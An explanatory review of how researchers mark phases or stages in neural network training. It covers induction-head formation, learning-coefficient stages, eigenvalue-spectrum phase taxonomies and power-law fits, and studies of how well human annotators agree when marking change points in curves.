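The 2022 research that made induction heads well known described their formation as a phase change early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve of language models with more than one layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also says they appear around the same time as a phase change in the loss, and adds that relatively little was known about how they emerge.

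Hoogland and colleagues tracked the parts of the induction mechanism separately. The two relevant first-layer heads attend more strongly to the previous token over the third and fourth stages, from step 6,500 to step 17,000. The matching behavior of the two second-layer heads rises in the fourth stage, which starts at step 8,500, along with in-context learning. These heads begin to read from and write to the same internal channels in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs visibly change. The formation of induction heads therefore starts at some point after step 900, at step 6,500 or at step 8,500, depending on the metric.

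Whether this period counts as one phase change or two stages depends mostly on how finely the observer divides training. The order of events is better established than the number of stages, and it makes mechanical sense because the second-layer heads depend on information from the first-layer heads. But the boundary between the two stages is set at the end of the small dip in the coefficient, and Hoogland and colleagues can only suggest that the dip may involve interactions between heads.

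Training on a related task follows a similar order. The transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) learn to predict sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the symbol before it. They start with uniform predictions, then predict from how often each symbol has occurred in the input, and then switch rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs of symbols. Relying on single-symbol counts appears to delay the correct solution.

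In larger models, the change can look much more gradual. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on some tokens affects the loss on others in the Pythia language models. Influence among tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at around step 128, strengthened for roughly the next 30,000 steps, and then appeared to decline. These step numbers can't be compared with those of the small model, which differed in size and training setup, but a process that long is hard to describe as a single sudden event.

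Influence also suggests a different place for the boundary. If the network moves from one kind of solution to another, theory predicts an extra contribution to influence proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the new solution. This contribution is largest when p is 1/2, in the middle of the change. Hoogland and colleagues instead put boundaries where the coefficient has stopped changing, at the start and end of the change.

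Lee and colleagues intervened in the training of a small language model by giving extra weight to repeated patterns during selected periods. The extra weight sped up the formation of the induction mechanism much more when applied just as the mechanism began to form than when applied earlier. This is stronger evidence that the period is special than any resemblance between curves, but it does not show exactly where the period begins or how many stages it contains.

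### Repeating the runs and changing the metric

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. All five language runs had the first four stages, and in three of them the procedure split the last stage in two. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with little variation between them.

The split is easy to understand from the table, where the coefficient rises by 8.6 per doubling of the step count in the fourth language stage but by only about 1.1 in the fifth. When the curve is that flat, a small fluctuation is enough to bring the slope within the tolerance or through zero. Hoogland and colleagues note that the estimates are also noisy late in training and draw no conclusions from possible subdivisions there. They used fewer random walks for the additional language runs to save computing time, which may have added to the noise.

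Noise is also a concern at the end of the regression run. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates with different random noise, the average standard deviation was 4.2, which is larger than the entire rise of 3.56 in the last stage. The stage is probably real, because the smoothing pools many checkpoints and the stage appears in all five runs, but no single pair of checkpoints could establish it.

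The agreement between seeds shows that different networks develop similarly when measured in the same way, but not whether two analysts using different smoothing or tolerances would divide one network's training into the same stages. Testing that would require varying those settings on a single run.

Changing the metric gave a very different division. Hoogland and colleagues calculated two common summaries of the curvature of the loss in the regression model. Both come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and depend mainly on the steepest directions. Three of the four boundaries did not appear in either summary. Curvature began to fall around step 20,000, halfway through the second stage, while the coefficient kept rising until step 40,000. Curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, close to the boundary at 126,000.

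Hoogland and colleagues conclude that curvature fails to detect finer changes in the loss landscape. The network's behavior partly supports this, since two of the boundaries that curvature missed are visible in the loss. But calling them missed assumes that the coefficient is correct. Someone who had started from curvature would have put a boundary near step 20,000 and could have said that the coefficient missed it.

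In the first version of the work, Hoogland and colleagues also checked the boundaries against the network's outputs. They recorded its outputs on fixed inputs throughout training, reduced them to their three main directions of variation, and looked for sharp turns and similar features in the resulting path. In the language model, these appeared at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The matches were looser in the regression model, where features appeared at 2,500 for the boundary at 1,000, 34,500 for the one at 40,000, and 106,100 for the one at 126,000. A fourth feature, at 168,900, fell well inside a stage. Whether the feature at 2,500 confirms the boundary at 1,000 depends on another choice of tolerance, in this case how close a feature must be to count as a match.

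### Boundaries placed partly by eye

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) used the same coefficient but also looked inside the network before deciding where its stages begin. Their standard transformer has one layer with two attention heads and learns to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. For each head, they drew heatmaps showing which numbers it copies to the output.

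The standard run is divided into three stages. In "initial learning", roughly the first hundred steps, the loss falls steeply and the coefficient climbs. In "head-overlapping", both level off, and the heatmaps show the two heads copying some of the same numbers. In "vocabulary-splitting", each head takes over separate ranges of numbers, and the coefficient falls. A network trained on lists with smaller gaps between neighboring numbers enters a fourth stage, "copy-suppression", in which one head copies every number and the other counteracts the copying.

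Urdshals and Urdshals say they placed stage boundaries by looking for some combination of significant changes in their measurements and patterns in the heatmaps that are "visible by eye". They did not fix which changes a boundary required, or how many. They also say that placing boundaries only at the high and low points of the measured curves, which is how they describe the method of Hoogland and colleagues, would remove the head-overlapping stage but keep the later ones.

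The disagreement is about how to treat a plateau in the coefficient, which rises, stays level for a while and then falls. Urdshals and Urdshals treat the plateau as a stage with a boundary at each end. Under the other rule, the plateau is the boundary between two stages, the rise and the fall, and is marked at a single point. Nobody disputes the measurements, or that the heads overlapped before they split.

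Urdshals and Urdshals argue that splitting the numbers between heads is a simpler solution than overlapping. Their evidence is that the coefficient falls as the split develops. Anyone can check this by comparing checkpoints from before and after the fall, so the main finding hardly depends on whether the earlier checkpoints count as a separate stage.

The heatmaps are essential because the coefficient cannot show what kind of change has taken place. It falls slightly even in a network with only one head, where the numbers cannot be divided between heads. Another metric can suggest the wrong moment for a stage boundary. Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the rank of the heads' matrices, which counts the independent patterns they can represent. In a network without layer normalization, this rank dropped considerably while the network still sorted with only 20% accuracy. The coefficient began to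 fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them.

Sorting the finished networks needs less visual judgment. The size of the weaker head's weights, relative to the combined size of all heads' weights, takes clearly separate values for vocabulary-splitting, copy-suppression and a third arrangement in which one head is almost switched off. Dating the change from one arrangement to another is harder because the ranges covered by one head shrink gradually to nothing before copy-suppression begins. Any single step chosen as the boundary is therefore partly a convention.

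### Phases as flat stretches

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, also treat plateaus as phases. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions. Their network controls a mouse that looks for cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. The cheese is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. Regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward earned by the current policy, the network's way of choosing moves. Because the grid has only 14,520 states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly.

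They define a phase as a period in which regret is approximately constant, and a phase transition as the change between two such periods. A typical run has three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Later it heads for the corner but passes through the cheese if that is on the way. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. These phases are the flat parts of a staircase-shaped graph, whereas the stages of Hoogland and colleagues are mostly the steep parts, so the numbers of phases in the two studies count different things.

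Elliott and colleagues expected from theory that the local learning coefficient would rise when regret drops, and it did. In 25 runs with the same settings, the average estimate was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They also tested whether the coefficient was simply a linear function of regret, which would put the three phases on a straight line. A statistical test on the 23 runs with all three phases rejected this.

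To label checkpoints automatically, however, they describe each phase as a set of policies instead of using regret. They assign a checkpoint to a phase if the network's policy is close enough to that set. The cutoff is 15% of the greatest possible distance. As with the polygons, the ideal policies have exact definitions, but they chose the tolerance. A few runs also pass through a phase that is not on their list, in which the mouse behaves perfectly only when it is on one side of the cheese.

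Elliott and colleagues tested how the cutoff affected their results, which few studies of this kind do. They counted the checkpoints between the start of one phase and the start of the next. For cutoffs from 8% to 16%, the distance from the second phase to the third stayed within 25% of its original value. The distance from the first to the second was more sensitive, with the largest increase, 43%, at a cutoff of 8.5%. Above 16%, the method detects the second phase too early because the cutoff is larger than the distance between the first two phases. Below 5%, it detects no phases.

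They say the cutoff has a minor effect on the boundaries within a range of values. That is fair for the order of the phases and for the second transition, but less so for the first, where the chosen cutoff of 15% is just below the point at which the method fails. The checkpoints are also spaced logarithmically, so a given percentage change in checkpoint number can mean a much larger change in training steps. The test includes only runs in which all three phases appear, so it does not measure how a stricter cutoff would affect a claim about the number of phases in a typical run.

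The two ways of drawing boundaries give different results in the third phase. The mouse's behavior barely changes there and regret stays almost constant, yet the coefficient gradually declines in every run as the network settles into simpler ways of representing the same policy. Elliott and colleagues count this as one phase, but a rule that marks the turning points of the coefficient would put a boundary in the middle of it.

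## Sorting weight matrices by the shape of their eigenvalue histograms

The phase boundaries in the transformers and the mouse network came from quantities measured over a whole training run. The method in Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) needs only one checkpoint and no data. It sorts individual weight matrices into six "phases of training" by the shape of their eigenvalue histograms.

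### What a random matrix looks like

One layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. Martin and Mahoney calculate

X = WᵀW / N

and find its M eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the layer stretches signals in M different directions. The histogram of these eigenvalues is the empirical spectral density, or spectrum for short.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and mathematicians know what the histogram should look like. If the entries have mean zero and variance σ², and γ = M/N, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the density of eigenvalues in a very large matrix as

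ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ)

between a lower edge λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and an upper edge λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)². Outside the edges the density is zero. With σ² = 1 and γ = 0.3255, the edges are at about 0.18 and 2.47. In a matrix with 400 columns, chance moves the largest eigenvalue by only about 0.02, so an eigenvalue of 5 would be clear evidence of structure.

A good fit to the law is much weaker evidence that structure is absent. Martin and Mahoney note that a network can generalize fairly well while its spectrum still looks random. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives an extreme case, in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random. Even if the first network imitated the second perfectly, its weights would look random.

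### Six named shapes

Martin and Mahoney call their scheme a "visual taxonomy" of "5+1" phases. The extra phase is rank-collapse, a degenerate case that they predicted from theory. They tested the scheme on MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, by varying the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The last column of the table lists the batch sizes at which each shape appeared in the first of the two layers they studied.

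| Phase | Shape of the histogram | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur curve fits all of it | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | The curve fits, except for a shelf of eigenvalues just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | The curve fits, except for one or more eigenvalues well above the edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The curve fits poorly, and the main mass trails off past any reasonable edge | Between 32 and 2 |
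| Heavy-tailed | A heavy-tailed model fits better, and there is no usable edge | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | Not seen |

The second layer showed only four of the five main shapes. Martin and Mahoney had to add an extreme penalty on the size of the weights to produce rank-collapse.

Each histogram in this experiment pools the final weights of ten networks, so the sequence in the table compares finished networks trained under different settings rather than one network over time. The polygon experiment similarly compared different amounts of data. In a single ordinary run with a batch size of 16, the first layer went from random-like to bulk+spikes within a few passes through the data and stayed there, while its largest eigenvalue rose slowly from about 3 to about 4. Martin and Mahoney illustrate a run through all five main phases, but that run is hypothetical.

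They say that the taxonomy can compare different architectures as well as describe order in time. The six shapes are configurations by the definitions used for the other cases. Summaries of the taxonomy can easily omit this. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), for example, describes a layer as moving from one heavy-tailed class to the next "as training continues".

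### Bleeding-out or a spike

The definitions distinguish eigenvalues "just above" the edge from those "well above" it but give no numerical threshold for either. Random matrix theory explains why a natural threshold is hard to find.

Suppose that training adds one simple pattern (a matrix of rank one) to a random matrix with σ² = 1. Let s be the squared size of the pattern divided by N. In a very large matrix, a pattern with s below √γ does not move the largest eigenvalue past the edge. Above that threshold, the largest eigenvalue is

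λ_max = (γ + s)(1 + 1/s).

The threshold is a phase transition, but the eigenvalue does not jump when s crosses it. At s = √γ, the formula puts the eigenvalue exactly at the upper edge, and it moves away slowly as s increases. With γ = 0.3255, the threshold is s = 0.571. When s is 10% above this, the eigenvalue is only 0.005 past the edge, well within the random fluctuation of 0.02 for a matrix with 400 columns. The displacement matches the fluctuation only when s is about 20% above the threshold. Because the eigenvalue moves outward continuously, the formula gives no point where bleeding-out ends and a spike begins.

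The edge is also uncertain. Training changes the variance of the random part of the weights, so the analyst has to estimate σ² from the same histogram. A 1% error in σ² moves an edge at 2.47 by 0.025, which is more than the random fluctuation.

Martin and Mahoney show that a matrix's label can depend on how the Marchenko-Pastur curve is fitted to its histogram. They fitted the curve to the first layer of MiniAlexNet in two ways. In the first fit, the curve ends where the main mass of the histogram ends, but the histogram has too few eigenvalues just below that point to match the curve. This gives a bulk and 9 spikes. In the second, the curve matches the histogram just below the edge and leaves a small shelf of eigenvalues above it. This gives either 18 spikes, or 9 bleeding-out eigenvalues and 9 spikes. They prefer the second fit if the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the bulk, but say that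 the difference can be hard to see in a single run. They write that how best to automate the choice "remains open".

Some spectra get two labels at once. In LeNet5, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, the bulk ends at about 3.5, a little mass lies between 3.5 and 5, and clear spikes extend to about 25. Martin and Mahoney describe this as bulk+spikes with bleeding-out at the edge. The description fits the histogram, but it means the phases are not mutually exclusive.

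Pooling many runs reduces the guesswork by making a small bump near the edge easier to see, but this doesn't help with a large model trained only once. Thamm and colleagues instead examine eigenvectors, the directions that belong to the eigenvalues. In a random matrix, the entries of an eigenvector follow a bell curve. In a network with layers 512 units wide, most eigenvectors passed a statistical test for this, but those belonging to the largest eigenvalues failed. The test checks whether a direction contains learned information, which matters more than how far its eigenvalue lies from a fitted edge. However, agreement with the bell curve declined over a range of eigenvalues, so this method also needs a cutoff.

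### Where a tail begins

The usual evidence for the heavy-tailed phase is a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues above some starting point λ₀ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. A power law forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) identifies the power law visually and then fits it.

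The standard estimate from the n eigenvalues above λ₀ is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀).

The software tries many values of λ₀ and keeps the one that minimizes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit.

If the tail follows a power law, moving λ₀ further out changes α only through noise. For other tails, α can change a lot. For example, a hypothetical spectrum whose density falls exponentially, as e^(−λ), has no power-law tail. With many eigenvalues, the formula still gives α = 2.7 if the tail starts at 1, 3.8 if it starts at 2 and 5.8 if it starts at 4, all of which look like reasonable exponents for a trained layer. The distance measure would probably reveal the poor fit in a large sample, but a tail may contain only a few dozen eigenvalues.

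The starting point can also be unclear in real spectra. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, plot the distance against λ₀ for one layer of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and find two minima of almost equal depth. They treat one as a good fit and the other as a bad one, and say that such near-ties are not uncommon. A small change in the weights could then make the software switch from one starting point to the other, and the exponent would jump even though the layer had hardly changed.

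### Assigning phases by best fit

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) makes the sorting less visual, because Martin and Hinrichs assign each matrix to whichever model fits best: the Marchenko-Pastur law, the same law with spikes, or a power law. They then divide the power laws by exponent into weakly heavy-tailed (above 6), heavy-tailed (2 to 6) and very heavy-tailed (1 to 2). With rank-collapse, this makes six classes, the same number as in the original scheme, but bleeding-out and bulk-decay are missing and the heavy-tailed phase is split into three.

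Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) classifies layers with exponents from 2 to 4 as well regularized and those above 4 as undertrained and nearly random. One layer of the image network InceptionV3, for which Martin and Mahoney measured an exponent of 5.26, is heavy-tailed under their scheme but nearly random under the 2026 paper's.

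This layer's exponent is doubtful. Martin and Mahoney warn that the estimator works reasonably well only between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the cutoffs at 4 and 6 are both outside that range. The layer's histogram also has two humps, and Martin and Mahoney could not tell whether its tail was truly heavy or only looked heavy because of the humps.

The cutoff at 2 has more theory behind it. Martin and Hinrichs argue that a layer has learned as much as it can without overfitting when α = 2, and that lower values may indicate overfitting. They use a model of learning from statistical physics to derive a separate condition for the same ideal state, which is that the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably scaled, should multiply to 1. They report that the two conditions agree well in a three-layer test network and in large pretrained ones. This agreement is the best argument that at least one of the cutoffs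 marks something real, since the definition of a slope does not require the product to be 1. The argument still depends on knowing which eigenvalues belong to the tail.

### Whether the tails are power laws

Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with four alternatives in the layers of well-known image networks. A power law, or a truncated one that falls off faster at the largest eigenvalues, always fitted better than an exponential, a stretched exponential or a log-normal distribution. The comparison only shows which of the five fits best, so even that one may describe the histograms poorly.

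Thamm and colleagues tested the power law directly with the Hill estimator, which calculates the exponent locally along the tail. A true power law should produce a long flat stretch in the resulting plot. The 512-unit network showed no such stretch, although its departure from a power law was not obvious on a log-log plot. Most of the other networks they examined also lacked a flat stretch, and significance tests of the fits supported these results.

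Martin and Hinrichs reply that a search for power laws is likely to fail if it does not estimate the exponent and the starting point together. The objection is reasonable against a test that fixes the starting point in advance, but less convincing against the Hill plot. That plot shows the estimate all along the tail, so a long power-law stretch should be visible wherever it starts, though a short one could be missed. They also concede that there is no ground truth for the spectrum that a trained layer would approach if it were infinitely large.

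Evidence from transformers is mixed. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares power-law, log-normal and exponential fits for the matrices used in attention. A power law consistently fitted one of these matrices better than an exponential did, across datasets and architectures. This shows only that the tail is heavy, not that it follows a power law.

### Kinds or ranges on a scale

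*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) replaces the separate models with one family of distributions, the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur family. The eigenvalues of an ordinary random matrix repel each other, so they rarely lie very close together. The family's parameter κ sets the strength of this repulsion. A matrix with a more rigid structure has weaker repulsion, a lower κ and a heavier tail. As κ goes to infinity, the distribution becomes the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law.

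Hodgkinson and colleagues trained MiniAlexNet with different batch sizes and drew curves from this family over the histograms. The fits look good across all five main phases, but κ alone does not distinguish every phase. It is infinite for random-like, bleeding-out and bulk+spikes, and the spikes come from correlations that the researchers add to the model separately. Only the later histograms need a finite κ, with values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001.

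In this picture, some of the original distinctions are still differences in kind, at least for an infinitely large matrix. An eigenvalue either has or hasn't separated from the bulk, and the bulk has either an upper edge (κ infinite) or a tail that goes on forever (κ finite). Other distinctions are differences in degree. Bleeding-out differs from bulk+spikes only in how far the eigenvalues have moved, and bulk-decay differs from heavy-tailed only in how low κ is. In a real layer with a few hundred eigenvalues, even the differences in kind blur, because a very large κ looks the same as an infinite one. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe a "smooth transition" between the phases.

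Their theory may also help explain the dispute over power laws. It predicts that the tail of a trained weight matrix's eigenvalue histogram is a power law cut off by an exponential. Such a tail can look straight over part of its range on a log-log plot without producing a long flat stretch in a Hill plot.

### Predicting quality from the exponent

According to *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), smaller exponents go with better performance on unseen data, so an analyst can compare pretrained networks without any data. This is the strongest practical argument for this line of work, and it does not depend on the six names. The comparison uses the exponent α as a continuous number, so the result is the same whether a layer with α = 4.1 is called heavy-tailed or nearly random.

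*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) notes, however, that the best layers have exponents near 2 rather than the lowest possible ones, and tries to explain why. Engineers have also started to use the idea. *HTMuon* (2026) describes a training algorithm designed to produce heavier-tailed weights.

A network whose spectrum looks healthier can still perform worse, at least when the networks being compared differ in architecture. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary language models with versions that limit the size of internal signals instead of normalizing them. In the largest comparison, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had exponents below 6, against 63.6% in the ordinary model. By the usual reading, the modified model was healthier, but its loss on unseen text was 27.9% worse.

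In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and they derive a new measure from Bayesian statistics. It is a free energy calculated from the final layer's weights alone, and it predicts quality well across many image and language models. When its one adjustable setting is optimal, it depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. That ratio is lowest, and the free energy therefore best, when all the eigenvalues are equal. A heavier tail is therefore not always better, and Wilson and colleagues derive an optimal heaviness, which in image models separates underfitting from overfitting. The free energy uses every eigenvalue of the layer, so nobody has to decide where the tail begins.

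## How far people agree when they mark changes in a curve

No published study appears to have measured how well people agree when they independently divide the same neural network training runs into phases. Urdshals and Urdshals, for example, placed the stages in their list-sorting transformers partly by eye, as a single team judging its own curves. The nearest evidence comes from people who marked changes in other kinds of data, mostly records of how fast software runs.

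One study used training curves, but its labels describe whole runs rather than changes within them. In *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check*, Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2024) needed examples of overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on unseen ones. They trained 12 small networks on each of 36 datasets. Two of the researchers then independently labeled the 432 loss histories "overfit", "non-overfit" or "uncertain", and agreed on 410 (95%).

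Most of the runs were not overfit, so two people who assigned labels at random in the right proportions would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Li and colleagues had 44 overfit runs, 375 non-overfit runs and 13 that they dropped as uncertain. If both labelers used the three labels in those proportions, they would agree on about 76% of runs by chance, and kappa would be about 0.78, which is still good agreement. But the labels don't record the step at which overfitting begins, which is harder to judge than whether a run overfits.

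### Scoring two sets of marks

Kappa works less well for boundaries, because people rarely choose exactly the same step and may not mark the same number of them. The usual measure is the F1 score with a tolerance window. Two marks match if they lie within the window of each other, and each mark can belong to only one match. Precision is the share of the first person's marks that have a match, recall is the share of the second person's, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For two people, this simplifies to

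F1 = 2 × number of matches / total number of marks.

The measured agreement between two people depends on the window, which is the largest distance at which two marks still count as a match. Suppose one person marks steps 100, 1,000 and 5,000 in a training run, and another marks 110 and 4,800. With a window of 10% of the step number, 100 matches 110 and 5,000 matches 4,800, so F1 = 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8. With a window of 5%, only the later pair matches and F1 falls to 0.4. At 3%, neither pair matches and F1 is zero. A fixed window of 10 steps gives 0.4, the same as the 5% window, but matches the early pair instead of the later one.

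Researchers who divide songs into sections often report results for two windows, 0.5 and 3 seconds, as in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Deep Audio Embeddings for Music Structure Analysis* (2026). On one collection of pop songs, the program in *Self-Similarity-Based and Novelty-based loss for music structure analysis* (2023) scored 0.713 against human annotations with the wider window and 0.399 with the narrower one. Part of the drop came from the program processing the music in half-second steps. Checkpoints impose a similar limit on training curves. If checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, any window narrower than that requires both people to pick the same checkpoint.

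A second measure, the covering metric, needs no window. It compares the stretches between marks by dividing the length that two stretches share by the length they span together, and it gives long stretches more weight. If the run in the example lasts 10,000 steps, the second person's division covers the first person's with a score of 0.82. The analyst still has to choose a time axis, though. On a logarithmic axis the score is 0.78, because the early stretches take up more of the axis.

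With more than two annotators, researchers often compute a one-versus-rest F1 by scoring each person against all the others. A mark counts toward precision if at least one other person made it, and recall is averaged over the others. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2022) also count the first point of every series as a mark made by everyone, to avoid dividing by zero when someone marks nothing.

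These conventions are reasonable, but they make the scores look high. Suppose four people see no change in a series and a fifth marks one. The four score 0.93 each and the fifth scores 0.67, so the mean is 0.88, even though no two people marked the same change. On the single-variable series of van den Burg and Williams, a program that never reports a change scores 0.645 on average against the human annotations.

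### Three annotation studies

Van den Burg and Williams asked eight data scientists and machine learning researchers to mark abrupt changes in 37 real series, including oil prices and the flow of the Nile, and in five simulated control series. The plots had no names, dates or values, so the annotators could not use outside knowledge.

Two later studies used the same annotation tool on the results of repeated software speed tests. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, recruited 11 performance engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, had 14 experts, ten of them co-authors of the study, annotate data from three large systems. All three studies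 aimed for five annotators per series and allowed a margin of five data points on either side of a mark.

| Data | Annotators | Series | One-versus-rest F1 | Rated "unsure" or "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed public and simulated series | 8 | 42 | Median about 0.9 | Not asked |
| Mozilla speed tests | 11 | 174 | Mean 0.76, median 0.79 | 30.3% |
| GraalVM, MongoDB and SAP HANA speed tests | 14 | 1,154 | Mean 0.87, median 0.93 | 33% |

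The annotators' agreement scores are well above zero, but a program that marks nothing also scores well above zero. Van den Burg and Williams therefore simulated how much agreement to expect by chance, and found that their annotators agreed significantly more than that on most series. The fixed margin also covers a larger share of a short series than of a long one. A margin of five points on either side spans 11 points, which is most of their shortest series (15 points) and about 1% of their longest (991 points).

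The control series are especially informative because the right answers are known. Four of them contained one change each, and five people looked at each series. The annotators found the change in 17 of 20 cases, always within three time steps of its true position, and saw no change in the other three. Two of those misses were in a series with a repeating pattern, where another annotator found the real change but also marked several false ones. All five annotators correctly left the fifth series unmarked. In these simple series, people disagreed much more about whether there was a change than about where it was.

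Experts disagree about whether a curve has changed even when someone else has already drawn the boundary. Behavior analysts often plot a person's behavior before and after a treatment begins and judge by eye whether it changed. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave five experts 1,024 simulated graphs with two phases each, and the experts agreed on only 75% of them on average. In a replication, *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods*, average agreement was 84.3%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.66.

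### Many marks that nobody else made

A high average F1 can hide a lot of disagreement about individual changes. In the data of Costa and colleagues, annotators marked 5,815 distinct change points, but two or more people marked only 3,286 of these, and all five marked only 618. Costa and colleagues explain that F1 dampens individual differences because it averages over several people's views, and they warn against relying on a single annotator. Series with few or no changes probably also raise the average, as in the invented case where one mark by one person still left a mean of 0.88. In the GraalVM data, annotators marked only 1.1 changes per series on average, and about 40% of individual scores in the whole study were a perfect 1.0.

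Besbes and colleagues report that 22% of 5,781 marks had no support from any other annotator, and 24% had support from all of them. These percentages overstate consensus because they count each person's mark separately, so a change that five people marked counts five times. If every series had five annotators, the 1,415 unanimous marks represent only about 283 distinct changes, compared with 1,275 that a single person marked. The ratio of lone to unanimous changes is then about 4.5, close to the 4.1 in the data of Costa and colleagues, although the two studies' mean F1 scores differ by 0.11.

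Some of the disagreement comes from differences between people. Individual Mozilla engineers averaged anywhere from one or two marks per series to as many as 14. They did not all see the same series, which may explain part of the gap, but Besbes and colleagues suggest that some engineers are more sensitive to subtle changes and so mark smaller ones.

Annotators agreed less on series they found harder. The correlation between perceived difficulty and agreement was −0.42 at Mozilla and −0.65 in the study by Costa and colleagues. Besbes and colleagues conclude that disagreement is largely confined to difficult series. The Mozilla correlation is too weak to support that conclusion, because in a linear model perceived difficulty would account for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

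The annotators in van den Burg and Williams's study did not know whether to mark a transition as a separate segment when the change took several time steps. Urdshals and Urdshals faced the same choice with the plateau in their coefficient.

### Gradual changes and stage names

How closely people agree on where a change occurs depends on how sharp the change is. In *MM-CleanJerk* (2026), a set of recordings of Olympic weightlifting, three people marked the same 12 moments in 246 lifts. Their marks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 video frames for the start of the first pull and 2.5 frames for the setup before it. Agreement was lowest for moments when the lifter gradually comes to rest. The list of moments was fixed in advance, so the three people could not disagree about how many there were.

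Naming the stretches between boundaries is a separate task, which sleep specialists do routinely when they divide a night's recording into waking, three stages of non-REM sleep (N1 to N3) and REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, which covers recordings of 50 people, kappa was 0.714 overall, 0.861 for REM and only 0.406 for N1, the lightest stage. Merging N1 and N2 raised the share of scorer pairs in agreement from 79.1% to 83.7%, so the number of categories affects how reliable the labels look. Agreement can be higher even with N1 scored separately, as in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, where three raters reached a kappa of 0.932 overall and 0.867 for N1.

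The names people give to segments may be less stable than the boundaries they draw, even when one person chooses both. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, assigned each segment one of seven functions, and repeated the work weeks or months later. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the functions, although the expert had invented the labeling scheme. Because the study had only one reader and a very interpretive task, it is at most a reason to test names and boundaries separately in training runs.

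### Phase transitions picked by hand

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a large database of learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples rather than training time. They wrote statistical tests for most of the odd shapes they studied, such as curves where error rises with more data. They did not write one for phase transitions, which they define as sudden improvements, because these are rare and spotting them is "somewhat subjective". Instead, they chose examples by hand, all from the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

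Yan and colleagues made these transitions disappear by rescaling the input features before training. This result is useful even if observers would not all pick the same curves, because anyone can compare the curves with and without rescaling. But without a detection rule or independent labelers, the examples cannot show how common phase transitions are.

A detector would not have shown what the shapes in the curves mean. A test for peaks found several statistically significant ones in the perceptron's curves, but they revealed little about how the network learns. Yan and colleagues traced them largely to the software, which at certain dataset sizes left only one or a few examples in the last batch and so disrupted training.

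*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also sorted curves over model size by hand, classifying 210 tasks by whether performance stayed near random up to a certain scale and then rose "substantially above random". Different readers could set different thresholds for "near" and "substantially".

### What carries over to training curves

The general pattern probably applies to neural networks too. Several researchers would likely place a sharp drop in the loss at nearly the same step. They would be more likely to disagree about whether a shallow feature counts, such as the small dip in the coefficient that defines the third language stage of Hoogland and colleagues. When a change is slow, they would also disagree about where to mark it. On the invented S-shaped accuracy curve, someone who marks the beginning of the rise and someone who marks its end would choose steps too far apart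 to fall within any of the percentage windows above.

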